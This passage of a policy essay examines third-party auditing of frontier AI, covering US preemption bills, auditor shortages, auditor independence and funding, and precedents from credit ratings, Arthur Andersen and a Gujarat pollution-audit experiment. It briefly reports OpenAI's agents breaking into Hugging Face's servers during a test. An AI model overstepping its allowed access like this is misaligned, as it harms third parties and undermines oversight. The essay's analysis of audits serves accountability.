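The elections of November 2026 then gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January, and Trahan began rewriting the bill. The main dispute is over pre-emption, or how far a federal law displaces state laws. The July text would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on third-party audits of frontier AI, and her office's July summary lists SB 315 among the state laws the bill was aimed at. Illinois could therefore have lost its audits before the first took place, though a similar federal audit would have replaced them. An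 outline Trahan released on 19 November would let stricter state laws survive. She had not released the full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to the changes. Her version would add audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting a separate bill on testing and auditing (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026).

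Obernolte hopes an AI bill from the summer will pass before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). That bill would give CAISI $100 million a year. The July summary of the FRONTIER Act mentions no such funding, so he may have meant a different bill.

Bills that haven't passed by 3 January lapse, and their sponsors have to reintroduce them. Quick progress after that looks unlikely. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a panel on 1 December at which a Republican state legislator from Utah and a privacy advocate both doubted that a comprehensive law would pass within a year. The third panellist, who heads a technology trade group, expected some progress but questioned how comprehensive any law would be.

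### Delay and the shortage of auditors

Critics usually object that compulsory audits before release delay products and help competitors, particularly in China. This argument has influence in Washington, where President Trump postponed an AI order in May 2026 because he worried it could weaken America's technological lead, according to Newsday (2026).

The delay would depend on how the developer organises the work. The AEF-1 standard suggests 20 business days of outside testing, so three releases a year would need 12 weeks. If the evaluators work while the developer runs its own tests, most of that time adds nothing to the schedule. If they get only the final checkpoint after everything else is done, each release slips by about four weeks. That is still shorter than the four to seven months by which UK AISI found open-weight models trailing closed ones on cyber tasks, but a company could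 lose its lead over another closed developer. An annual audit delays no release, which may partly explain why Illinois could pass an audit requirement with so little opposition.

The shortage of auditors is the stronger objection. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that about 30 models will exceed 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If these are running totals, about 57 new models a year would exceed that threshold between 2027 and 2030. Testing each of them properly before release would take far more evaluators than now exist. Annual audits need fewer people because their number depends on how many large developers there are, and there will probably be far fewer large developers than models.

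More staff wouldn't be enough if nobody knows how to do the audits. In comments on OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that the blueprint's third-party audits rely on methods "that do not yet exist". Matt Schruers, the trade group head on the December panel, said lawmakers first have to define what an audit would measure and against which standard. He represents companies that would have to pay for audits, but he has a point, because two competent auditors could reach different verdicts on the same company if they measured different things.

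These rules seem designed to allow for a shortage of auditors. Illinois and California both give developers until 2028 to comply. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would have a year to hire a verifier after the government first licensed one that could take on a client, and federal auditors would report to Congress annually on whether there were enough verifiers. The EU lets developers go without an evaluator if they can't find one.

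A fixed starting date is probably the best of these solutions. Auditors know when they will have customers, so they have a reason to hire and train people now. The EU's exception gives them much less reason to do so, since a developer may release its model whether or not evaluators are available. A weakness of the federal version is that the largest developers would never need a verifier if the government never licensed a suitable one.

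### What can happen to a voluntary agreement

Supporters of compulsory audits reply that companies and governments can narrow or drop a voluntary arrangement whenever it becomes inconvenient. One example is the executive order Trump signed on 2 June 2026, which encourages developers to give the government access to advanced models before release. The access period was 90 days in earlier drafts but 30 in the signed order, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) quotes a consultant who attributes the postponement of the 90-day version to pressure from industry, including the investor David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI. Trump had also ended an earlier federal review 17 months before he signed the order.

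The details of the new arrangement stayed confidential. On 9 September, a coalition of advocates was still asking the president to publish the framework that put the order into effect (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). If a company gave the government a week with a model instead of a month, outsiders could not tell whether it had broken the agreement.

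Companies can weaken their promises in the same way. In September, Altman promised assessors access like an employee's, but by November OpenAI had signed contracts that gave them considerably less. Customers who had relied on the promise could complain, but regulators had no audit law to enforce.

Voluntary agreements can go further than any legislature has yet gone. No American law required Anthropic to give METR's team employee-like access, but Anthropic did so within weeks of promising it. A statute with the same terms would have taken years to pass, if it passed at all. But Anthropic can also decide not to renew the arrangement.

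Laws can be undone too. A December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and Congress may still preempt SB 315. But either would take a public fight in court or in Congress, and the audits would still be required until the law's opponents won.

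## How auditors are paid and what payment does to independence

When the Illinois audits begin, each developer will choose and pay its own auditor, as most companies do when they have their accounts audited. This auditee-pays model is weak because the auditor may have to criticise its own customer. The problem is unusual in AI because some of the best-known assessors take no money from developers but still need their goodwill.

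### Money, access, staff ties and freedom to publish

Independence has at least four parts, and an auditor can have one without the others.

Money is the most obvious threat to an auditor's independence. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that an auditor who publishes an unfavourable report has to wonder, "Is my business going to dry up?" Payment in kind raises the same concern. METR used OpenAI's models for free in the Hugging Face investigation, and would otherwise have had to pay for them or use them much less.

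An assessor that takes no fee can still depend on a developer for access. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes its first Frontier Risk Report, for which it used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used them. Any of the four could refuse access next time. METR would lose no fees, but it could report much less about that company, and donors presumably support METR because it can examine the newest models.

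METR disclosed that its wish not to discourage future invitations had affected its Hugging Face report. Dependence on access may be harder to remove than dependence on fees, because a donor can replace a developer's fees but only OpenAI can provide access to its next model.

**Staff ties** connect auditing organizations to AI companies. Beth Barnes, who founded METR in 2022, had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* Miles Brundage led OpenAI's policy research and AGI readiness teams before he launched AVERI, a non-profit that promotes frontier AI auditing. It would be hard to staff an audit without such people, since much of the relevant knowledge is inside the companies. They might be lenient with former colleagues, but their experience might also help them find problems.

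The more worrying case is an auditor who hopes the developer will hire them next. Hashim (2026), in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, describes a run of outside experts joining AI companies and compares it to the revolving door between regulators and industry. Median pay for American professors in the relevant fields is $80,000 to $124,000, and an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much. One of the people who moved was Dean Ball, who joined OpenAI about five months after he appeared among the co-authors of *Frontier AI Auditing*. That paper recommends cooling-off periods between industry and audit roles. (Ball was a policy analyst, not an auditor, and the paper notes that its authors don't all endorse every claim in it.)

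The last part is **freedom to publish**. An assessor in the lowest tier of Anthropic's scheme needs the company's permission to publish, and Transluce can't publish results on OpenAI's internal-only models. An unpaid assessor under terms like these may be less useful to the public than a paid one who can publish everything.

### Where the assessors' money comes from

METR runs on donations. Its supporters include The Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, several foundations, people from the trading firm Jane Street, and UK AISI. A small part of its income comes from a contract to give technical help to the European AI Office. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier developers. METR's *Featured Research* adds that it takes no compensation for its risk assessments, which include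 the Hugging Face investigation.

In August 2026 METR announced that it had received about $71 million in funding commitments over the previous six months. CNBC compares this with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. Commitments can cover several years, though, so yearly income may have grown less than the comparison suggests. METR isn't short of money for now, but it has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and Barnes says it has struggled to hire enough researchers.

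Donations can also create conflicts. In September the writer Kevin Bass claimed that METR's funding can be traced back to Anthropic. He argues that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, has Anthropic shares that help to fund the foundation Good Ventures and the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, and that these in turn support METR. Protos reported the claim in *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* but says it has not checked it. Moskovitz says the shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. Coefficient Giving's chief executive says the shares did not literally go to his organisation.

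Neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving appears on METR's published list of supporters, though the list is incomplete. Even if some of the money did reach METR, nobody has shown that it changed a finding. But the accusation does point to a gap in METR's stated ban, which covers a developer's employees but not outside shareholders, even though a shareholder could lose far more from a damaging report. Forbes put the Anthropic stake Moskovitz donated at up to 0.8% of the company, and Protos values that stake at more than $7 billion. METR could address this by publishing its large donors' stakes in the companies it assesses.

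Philanthropic funding may also push auditors in the opposite direction, because donors who fund research on catastrophic risk might find alarming results more interesting. METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold, which is a small piece of evidence that METR can still report unalarming results.

The four assessors in OpenAI's pilots don't all have the same financial relationship with the company:

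- **Transluce** says that neither it nor its staff will accept payment for the pilot. OpenAI will cover the cost of computing and provide devices and a temporary workspace.
- **METR** has a general policy that rules out a fee. It does accept free use of developers' models.
- **Apollo Research** will get the tools and computing it needs for its tests, according to the terms that Mowshowitz quotes. It is less clear whether OpenAI also pays it a fee, and figures for Apollo's overall income are hard to find.
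- **Goodfire** will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and here too it is unclear whether OpenAI pays. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

The Goodfire report is awkward even if no one pays a fee, because a company that might sell itself to a client has a reason to keep that client happy. But turning down $5 billion suggests that Goodfire values its independence.

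AVERI's policy on donations differs from METR's. When AVERI launched in January 2026, Fortune reported that it had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million. Its funders included Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for licensed AI verifiers, and the AI Underwriting Company, which insures AI systems. It had also accepted donations from current and former employees of frontier developers, as long as they weren't executives. Brundage believed that such people want to see more accountability. This is plausible, but their shares in the developers would presumably be worth less after a scandal.

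Vals AI is a for-profit startup that builds tests of how well models do the work of particular industries. It announced a $40 million funding round in August and grew from eight employees to about 30 during the year. Its investors will eventually want a return, so Vals needs paying customers. If most of them are buyers of AI, such as hospitals and banks, its interests may fit theirs quite well, but if most are developers, it will face the same pressure as any auditor paid by the companies it audits.

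Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture's Faculty is the clearest example of the auditee-pays model. Anthropic says it will fund the work directly because of its "importance and urgency", but that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. Faculty has a rich parent company, so it could survive losing Anthropic as a client more easily than a small non-profit could. But Accenture may hope to sell Anthropic other services, or to sell Anthropic's models to its own customers.

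### What an honest report can cost

Suppose an auditor finds a serious fault in a developer's safeguards and has to decide how plainly to report it. The figures here are illustrative, apart from the size of the fine. The auditor expects four more engagements from this developer at $600,000 each, and thinks a critical report would bring a 50% chance of losing them all. The expected cost of an honest report is

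0.5 × 4 × $600,000 = $1.2 million.

If the auditor softens the report, there is a 20% chance that the truth comes out and a regulator imposes a fine. The AI policy researcher Keller Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, gives a real example of such a fine, the $745,000 that the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX had to pay. The expected cost of a soft report is then

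0.2 × $745,000 = $149,000.

The auditor loses about eight times as much by being honest as it would expect to pay in fines for being dishonest. For honesty to pay, the expected damage to its reputation has to make up the difference of $1,051,000. Its reputation suffers only if the truth comes out, which happens one time in five, so that damage would have to be worth about $5.3 million, or nearly nine lost engagements of the same size.

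| Change to the example | Expected cost of an honest report | Expected fine for a soft one | Further loss needed if caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,200,000 | $149,000 | $5.3 million |
| The chance of detection rises from 20% to 50% | $1,200,000 | $372,500 | $1.7 million |
| The fine is ten times as large | $1,200,000 | $1,490,000 | None |
| Only 10% of each fee is profit | $120,000 | $149,000 | None |
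| Somebody else assigns auditors, whatever they reported before | $0 | $149,000 | None |

The fourth row shows how much depends on what the auditor loses when a client leaves. A large firm can move its staff to other work, so it loses only the profit. A small firm with specialised staff keeps paying them, at least for a while, so it loses closer to the whole fee.

Whether reputation can protect independence where other safeguards fall short depends on what clients want. If developers want an auditor whom regulators and customers believe, one exposed cover-up could ruin the auditor's business. But developers who mainly want a certificate may not mind an auditor known for being lenient. Frontier developers are also few enough that each will know how an auditor treated the others.

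METR's fees in the example are zero, but it could still lose access to the next model after a critical report, and it has no obvious way to put a dollar value on that loss. Reputation should matter more to METR than to a firm with other lines of business, because donors would have little reason to support an evaluator that nobody believed.

### Credit ratings and Arthur Andersen

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled home loans into securities and paid credit rating agencies to judge how safe the securities were. According to Scholl, a bank that was denied the top rating, AAA, could take its business to a more compliant agency. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated AAA in 2006 were later downgraded.

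That number doesn't prove that payment corrupted the ratings, because the agencies also used poor models and hardly anyone expected house prices to fall across the whole country. Better evidence comes from a change in who paid. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, while Standard & Poor's kept charging investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds. Moody's gave higher ratings while it was the only one charging issuers. After Standard & Poor's switched, its ratings rose and the gap closed, which could happen without anyone taking a bribe.

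The penalties came years later. Standard & Poor's settled with the American authorities for $1.375 billion in 2015, and Moody's for about $864 million in 2017. They are still the two largest rating agencies. Scholl argues that it would have made no sense for an agency to behave differently, since it would have lost customers immediately and the penalties were a decade away.

Losing its reputation can destroy an auditor, as happened to Arthur Andersen. Andersen was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world and audited Enron, an energy company that hid its debts and went bankrupt in December 2001. Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in 2002, and its clients left. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then little of the firm remained.

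The threat was real, but it didn't make Andersen expose Enron. The partners who handled the account had a large and certain income from it every year, while the collapse of the whole firm must have seemed remote. Andersen's collapse may also have weakened the threat for other firms. Scholl says governments have since chosen not to put large accounting firms out of business, because so few remain. Regulators would face the same problem sooner in AI, since METR alone is working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI and few organisations could replace it.

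### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on auditor pay comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). The regulator already required many plants to have a yearly environmental audit, and each plant chose and paid its auditor. Auditors needed the regulator's certification and could not audit the same plant more than three years running, so the system already had two of the safeguards that people now propose for AI.

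The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose 233 of them for a new system and left the rest with the old one. The new system changed several things together:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could no longer choose.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of from the plant.
3. Independent engineers went back to a random sample of plants and repeated some of the measurements.
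4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the engineers.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, the fine dust in smoke, but repeat measurements found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, as would be expected if they had made up numbers to please clients. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied.

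The new system also reduced emissions at its plants by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others (a standard deviation measures how much plants typically differ from the average). The effect was modest, but most of it came from the dirtiest plants. Factories presumably cut emissions because they realized that a bad reading would now reach the regulator.

Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly on the plants they audited under the new one. This is the most useful result for AI because it suggests that the system mattered more than the auditors' character. Choosing assessors with good values, as OpenAI arguably did in November, would not be enough if their future work depended on the developer's approval.

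The experiment tested several changes together, so it can't establish how much of the improvement came from central payment. The repeat measurements alone may have produced much of it. In the worked example, they correspond to a higher chance of detection, while random assignment removes the cost of reporting honestly.

Frontier AI also differs from factories in ways that make the package harder to copy. An engineer can put a probe in a chimney and get nearly the same reading as the auditor. A second team checking an audit of a frontier model would need the same checkpoints, logs and interviews, and could still honestly disagree with the first team about what the evidence meant. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and a sizeable market of auditors, while frontier AI has about half a dozen large developers and perhaps as many assessors who could examine them. Even with random assignment, a developer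 would soon meet every possible auditor, though it still couldn't drop one for a single critical report.

### Safeguards that leave the developer paying

Most proposals for AI auditing are milder than the Gujarat package. Brundage and colleagues call for auditors to disclose their financial relationships, for standard contract terms that prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and for cooling-off periods when people move between auditors and AI companies in either direction. They also want the field to urgently explore other ways of paying auditors.

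Disclosure is the easiest safeguard to adopt. Transluce, for example, plans to list the access requests that OpenAI declined. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes some of the confidentiality and publication terms in its work with outside testers. Critics can disclose their interests too. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that the magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, which helps readers decide how far to trust the article's verdict. But disclosure does not change the incentive that payment creates. Before 2008, investors relied on credit ratings even though they knew that banks paid for them.

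The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluators. Readers can compare its 20-day guideline with deadlines like SecureBio's for GPT-6 Astra. Transluce will use the standard to document the conditions of its pilot.

The standard could also help evaluators bargain. One assessor that insists on 20 days may lose the work to a less demanding rival, but if every serious assessor insists, the developer cannot turn to a less demanding one. AEF-1 is voluntary, so this depends on evaluators all insisting on it. SecureBio still accepted its short deadline, though publishing the standard made the shortfall visible.

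**Revenue limits** are meant to keep an auditor from depending too much on any one client. Under EU rules for auditors of listed companies, a firm that has received more than 15% of its fees from one client for three years in a row must tell the client's audit committee and discuss what to do about it. A strict 15% limit would be almost impossible to meet in frontier AI. Six companies signed the White House Accord, and an auditor that worked only for those six and earned the same from each would get nearly 17% of its income from each. To stay under the limit, it would need other business, such as testing products for hospitals or banks.

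**Rotation** limits how long an auditor can work for the same client. US law requires the lead partner on a company's audit to step aside after five years, and the EU generally requires the company to change firms after ten. If rotation left our auditor with one future engagement to lose instead of four, its expected loss from reporting honestly would fall from $1.2 million to $300,000, which is still twice the expected fine. A new auditor would also have to learn the developer's systems from scratch, using up scarce time when an embedded team has perhaps six weeks. Gujarat's limit on repeat audits had not stopped auditors there from filing false reports.

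**Cooling-off periods** address staff ties by making people wait before moving between a developer and its auditor. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A short wait probably wouldn't do much to deter someone whose salary is about to triple, while a long one might discourage good researchers from becoming auditors, and METR already has trouble hiring. It might be better to require the wait only when assessors want to join the company they have just examined.

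Technical measures can hide an evaluator's tests from the developer. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which, according to staff at Google DeepMind, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". A developer that can't see the prompts can't train its model on them or argue beforehand about which are fair. This makes the evaluator more independent, though Google can still decide whether to run another pilot.

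Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that has inspected American accounting firms since the Enron scandal, with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. Of the safeguards that leave the developer paying, this one seems the most promising, because it raises the chance of detecting a soft report. In the worked example, raising that chance from 20% to 50% cuts the reputational loss needed to deter one from $5.3 million to $1.7 million. The new body would have to repeat some of the auditors' work, though, because a soft report with complete paperwork would pass a check of the paperwork alone.

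### The dispute over licensed private verifiers

Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, thinks the government should license the auditors. Fathom proposed its system of independent verification organisations (IVOs) in June 2025. The government would set the safety outcomes it wanted and license private bodies to test whether developers achieved them. In the version Scholl describes, a developer could choose to take part, and certification would partly protect it from legal liability. An IVO that failed to secure the outcomes could lose its licence. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic had described a similar market in 2023, in which the private regulators could also punish the companies they oversaw.

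Freedman told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to rely on the large laboratories for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff" to stay in favour. The risk of losing a licence gives them a reason not to. He also argues that independent verifiers would separate technical facts from political decisions. Private bodies can probably hire specialists and change their methods faster than a government agency can.

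Scholl agrees about the problem but thinks the proposed solution would fail. A developer that can choose among several IVOs will prefer the fastest and cheapest, which gives each IVO a reason to do the minimum the government requires. The rating agencies also had government certification, and it didn't help. Customers may not correct the problem either. Building buyers want a strict fire code because they would suffer in a fire, but the buyer of an AI product may bear only a small part of the harm it could do to others. Scholl thinks some buyers might even take light checking as a sign that the developer had concentrated on features. He also doubts that facts can be kept separate from politics, noting that vaccines are safe and still became politically contested.

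The disagreement is about whether the government would actually revoke a licence. In the worked example, an auditor needs to fear losing about $5.3 million, and a licence that covers all its business could easily be worth that much. If regulators revoked licences promptly, Freedman's system could work even though developers chose and paid the verifiers. The precedents favour Scholl. Gujarat's auditors also needed the regulator's certification, yet most violations went unreported. With only three or four licensed verifiers, the government would hesitate to remove one, for the same reason it hesitates with accounting firms.

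Random assignment would require less courage, but Scholl thinks it would also destroy the competition that is supposed to make verifiers improve. He has a point if every licensed verifier gets the same share of the work regardless of performance. But the regulator could give more assignments to verifiers whose findings held up when somebody checked them. Verifiers would then compete to be accurate, much as Gujarat's auditors did when their pay depended on accuracy.

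Freedman says Fathom helped draft the FRONTIER Act, and the July text addresses some of these objections. The largest developers couldn't opt out of its licensed verifiers or keep a finding from the government. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, has told one of the bill's sponsors that the company supports these requirements. But the developer would still choose and pay the verifier, and could choose another when the contract ended. A small amendment would have the developer nominate three licensed verifiers and the Commerce Department pick one. The developer could still exclude an organisation it had good reason to distrust, but couldn't be sure of getting the most lenient verifier.

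## Whether independent audits need public money

Even if the Commerce Department picked the verifier, the developer would still pay it. The public could pay instead, but people use "public funding" for several different arrangements, and an argument for one doesn't always support the others.

A government can pay private auditors out of taxes. The European AI Office's contract with METR comes close to this, though it covers technical help rather than audits of particular companies. A government can also employ its own testers, as Britain does at UK AISI. Or it can pass a law that makes developers pay into a fund, and let an independent board hire the auditors. This levy costs taxpayers very little because the money comes from the developers.

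The arrangements differ in whom an auditor has to please. A private auditor with a government contract depends on the officials who renew it, and a government tester depends on ministers. An auditor paid from a levy depends on the board, so developers would have good reason to lobby over who sits on it.

### The argument for public money

The case for public money has four premises:

1. Audits benefit people who don't pay for them.
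2. No private payer has both enough money and the right incentive.
3. A public body can get the expertise and access that an audit needs.
4. Public money doesn't make auditors dependent in some worse way.

The first premise, that audits benefit people who don't pay for them, is hard to dispute. Hugging Face had no part in the test during which OpenAI's agents broke into its servers. An audit that prevented the attack would have helped Hugging Face and everyone who keeps models there, and none of them would have paid for it. Scholl makes a similar point about company accounts, where lenders and shareholders bear much of the loss from a bad audit.

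On its own, though, this is only an argument for making somebody pay. The company that creates the risk is the obvious candidate, much as factories pay for their own filters. Justifying the use of taxes requires showing that nobody else can pay without compromising the audit.

### What the audits would cost

Brundage and colleagues give rough prices for each assurance level, "with very high uncertainty". To estimate a yearly cost from these prices, suppose that six large developers each make seven releases a year that need an audit. Six is the number of companies that signed the White House Accord, and seven is a guess.

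| Level | Rough price | Yearly bill for six developers |
|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1** | $300,000 to $600,000 per audit | $13 million to $25 million for 42 audits |
| **AAL-2** | About $1 million or more per audit | $42 million or more for 42 audits |
| **AAL-3 or AAL-4** | Several million dollars a year | $30 million, at an assumed $5 million per developer |

The cost in the last row looks low only because it counts developers instead of releases. The assumed $5 million is at least plausible. A team of six specialists, the size of METR's team at Anthropic, would cost $3 million a year if each specialist cost $500,000 including overheads. But if six people are too few, as Krell argues, the cost rises quickly.

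These prices may leave out much of the cost of computing. METR used roughly $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free in the Hugging Face investigation, about as much as a whole AAL-1 audit costs. That investigation involved an unusual amount of reading. If every audit needed as much computing, and the payer covered it so that auditors didn't accept gifts from developers, the AAL-2 bill would rise from $42 million to about $59 million.

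Either sum is small for companies of this size, so the second premise depends mostly on whether any private payer would want an honest audit enough to pay for it.

### Donors, buyers and insurers

Donors have enough money to fund independent audits for now. METR's $71 million in commitments would pay for a year of AAL-2 audits at all six developers, with $29 million left over. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) called philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient. The amount looks like less of a problem since METR's announcement, but donors can still lose interest, and an auditor can't promise years of continuous monitoring on grants that may run out first.

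Donors also have better motives than an auditor's client does, since they gain nothing from a flattering report. But opponents can use an auditor's donors to discredit its findings, and can persuade a government to ignore a report without finding a mistake in it. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose donors support a lot of research on AI risk.

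Buyers could also pay for audits, and Brundage and colleagues list companies in high-stakes or regulated industries among the possible payers. But each buyer has a reason to wait for another to pay first. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) report in *AI Governance through Markets* that some suppliers of AI services have promised to cover their customers' losses without limit to keep up sales. Customers with that promise have even less reason to pay for an audit.

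Miles Brundage hopes that large companies will demand audits before they buy AI systems, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes writing audit requirements into government purchasing. Both measures would bring auditors more work, but the developer would probably still choose and pay them.

Insurers look more promising, because an insurer that misjudges a risk loses money. Brundage and colleagues call them "natural principals for auditing services". Tomei and colleagues describe how commercial property insurers raised premiums for buildings in disaster-prone areas. Some owners then put on new roofs to get a lower premium, which made the buildings safer.

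AI harms are harder to insure against than storms. Insurers know how often storms come and roughly what they cost, but they have no comparable record for frontier models. Many businesses also rely on the same few models, so one fault could produce claims from all of them at once. It is often unclear who is legally liable when an AI system causes harm, so insurers can't easily tell what they are covering.

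There is a deeper problem that better data wouldn't fix. Suppose a $1 million audit would halve the yearly chance of a $20 billion accident, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. The expected saving to everyone together is

0.0005 × $20 billion = $10 million,

so the audit is worth ten times its price. But suppose the developer's policy pays out at most $500 million. The insurer's expected saving is then

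0.0005 × $500 million = $250,000,

and it won't buy the audit. The numbers are invented, but any insurer with a limit on its payouts will undervalue audits that prevent losses far above the limit, and those are the losses that most worry the people who want frontier audits.

Tomei and colleagues suggest that catastrophe bonds could help cover very large losses. Investors in these bonds earn interest but lose their money if a defined disaster happens, so they would want good evidence about the risk. The bonds would raise the limit on losses that can be covered but not remove it, and the definition of the disaster might not match the actual damage.

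### A fund that developers pay into

The remaining private option is a pooled fund. Koivula and Tlaie take their model from Germany, where a steam boiler explosion at a brewery killed one person in 1865. More than 20 business owners then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, and this association became the first of the TÜV inspection bodies.

Under the plan, frontier developers would each contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI to a fund that would select and pay the assessors, so no assessor would depend on the company it examines for work. An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The Frontier Model Forum could provide the first money, for example by expanding the AI Safety Fund it already supports. The plan also includes entry requirements for assessors, rotation after a set period, and a protected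 channel for reporting interference.

In July 2025, when the leading companies' yearly capital spending ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion, each company's contribution came to about $10 million to $50 million. Koivula and Tlaie point out that large American companies pay similar amounts to have their accounts audited.

Capital spending has since grown a great deal. Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, counted what the four companies planned to spend after their first-quarter results. At the proposed rate, they would owe

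0.0005 × $725 billion = $362.5 million,

or about $91 million each on average. This is an upper limit, because the total includes warehouses, ordinary cloud computing and much else. If a quarter of it went to general-purpose AI, the fund would get $91 million a year from the four. It could pay the $42 million bill as long as at least 12% of the spending counted.

The formula also has a flaw, because the four don't include OpenAI or Anthropic, which make some of the models that most need auditing. Both companies rent much of their computing from companies that own data centres, so a charge on capital spending would fall largely on their suppliers. A supplier might pass the charge on in its prices, but it would be simpler to base contributions on the computing a developer uses, whether owned or rented.

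The fund would also be limited more by a shortage of auditors than by money. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January that the organisations that assess frontier AI had only a few hundred full-time staff doing that work. At $500,000 each, $362.5 million would pay for 725 staff. For the first few years, the fund might do more good by training auditors than by commissioning extra audits.

The more serious weakness is that joining would be voluntary. The German business owners had a strong reason to join, since a boiler explosion could wreck their own premises, but a developer may bear only a small part of the harm its model causes. It could stay out and save the money, or join and then leave after a critical report. If the fund worried about losing its largest contributor, it would have much the same conflict of interest as an auditor trying to keep its largest client.

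A law could fix this by making the contributions compulsory. Developers would provide the money, the board would have the incentive to get accurate reports, and taxpayers would have to cover at most the cost of collection. The second premise therefore holds only when payment is voluntary, and funding the audits requires legal compulsion more than public money.

Another advantage of a levy based on size over fees per audit is that a developer can't save money by bundling changes into fewer releases.

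### Expertise and access at two government institutes

If governments do pay, they still need competent people and access to the models. Britain and the United States both have institutes that try to get these. The American institute, CAISI, recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* compares the two in detail. (Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker in the dispute over METR's donors.)

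| | UK AISI | CAISSI, formerly CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| **Budget** | About £66 million ($89 million) a year, with another £120 million announced in October 2026 | $10 million a year; about $15 million in 2026 with a loan |
| **Staff** | Over 100 technical staff | Less than a third of UK AISI's total |
| **Power to compel developers** | None | None |
| **Access to models** | Voluntary | Voluntary |
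| **Publication** | Publishes many of its methods and findings | No assessments since June 2026 |
| **Political position** | Works closely with other government bodies; a senior official advises the prime minister | No permanent director; staff report informally to a White House office |

Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, calls UK AISI the best-funded agency of its kind in the world. The agency's supply-chain test of GPT-6 Astra suggests that the money has bought expertise. Transformer reports that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found.

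The American institute seems to have talented staff. Paul Christiano, who used to lead model alignment work at OpenAI, is its head of AI safety, and in 2025 CAISI found the two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent. But the institute has far fewer people. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told Congress that it is hard to recruit experts who could easily earn more elsewhere, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

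In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues studied nine auditing systems in fields such as aviation, nuclear power, medical software and company accounts. They found that public bodies did more of the auditing themselves where the risks were severe, the information was sensitive and a few companies dominated the market. Comparing AI with those fields, they estimate that a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU may need hundreds of public employees to audit advanced AI.

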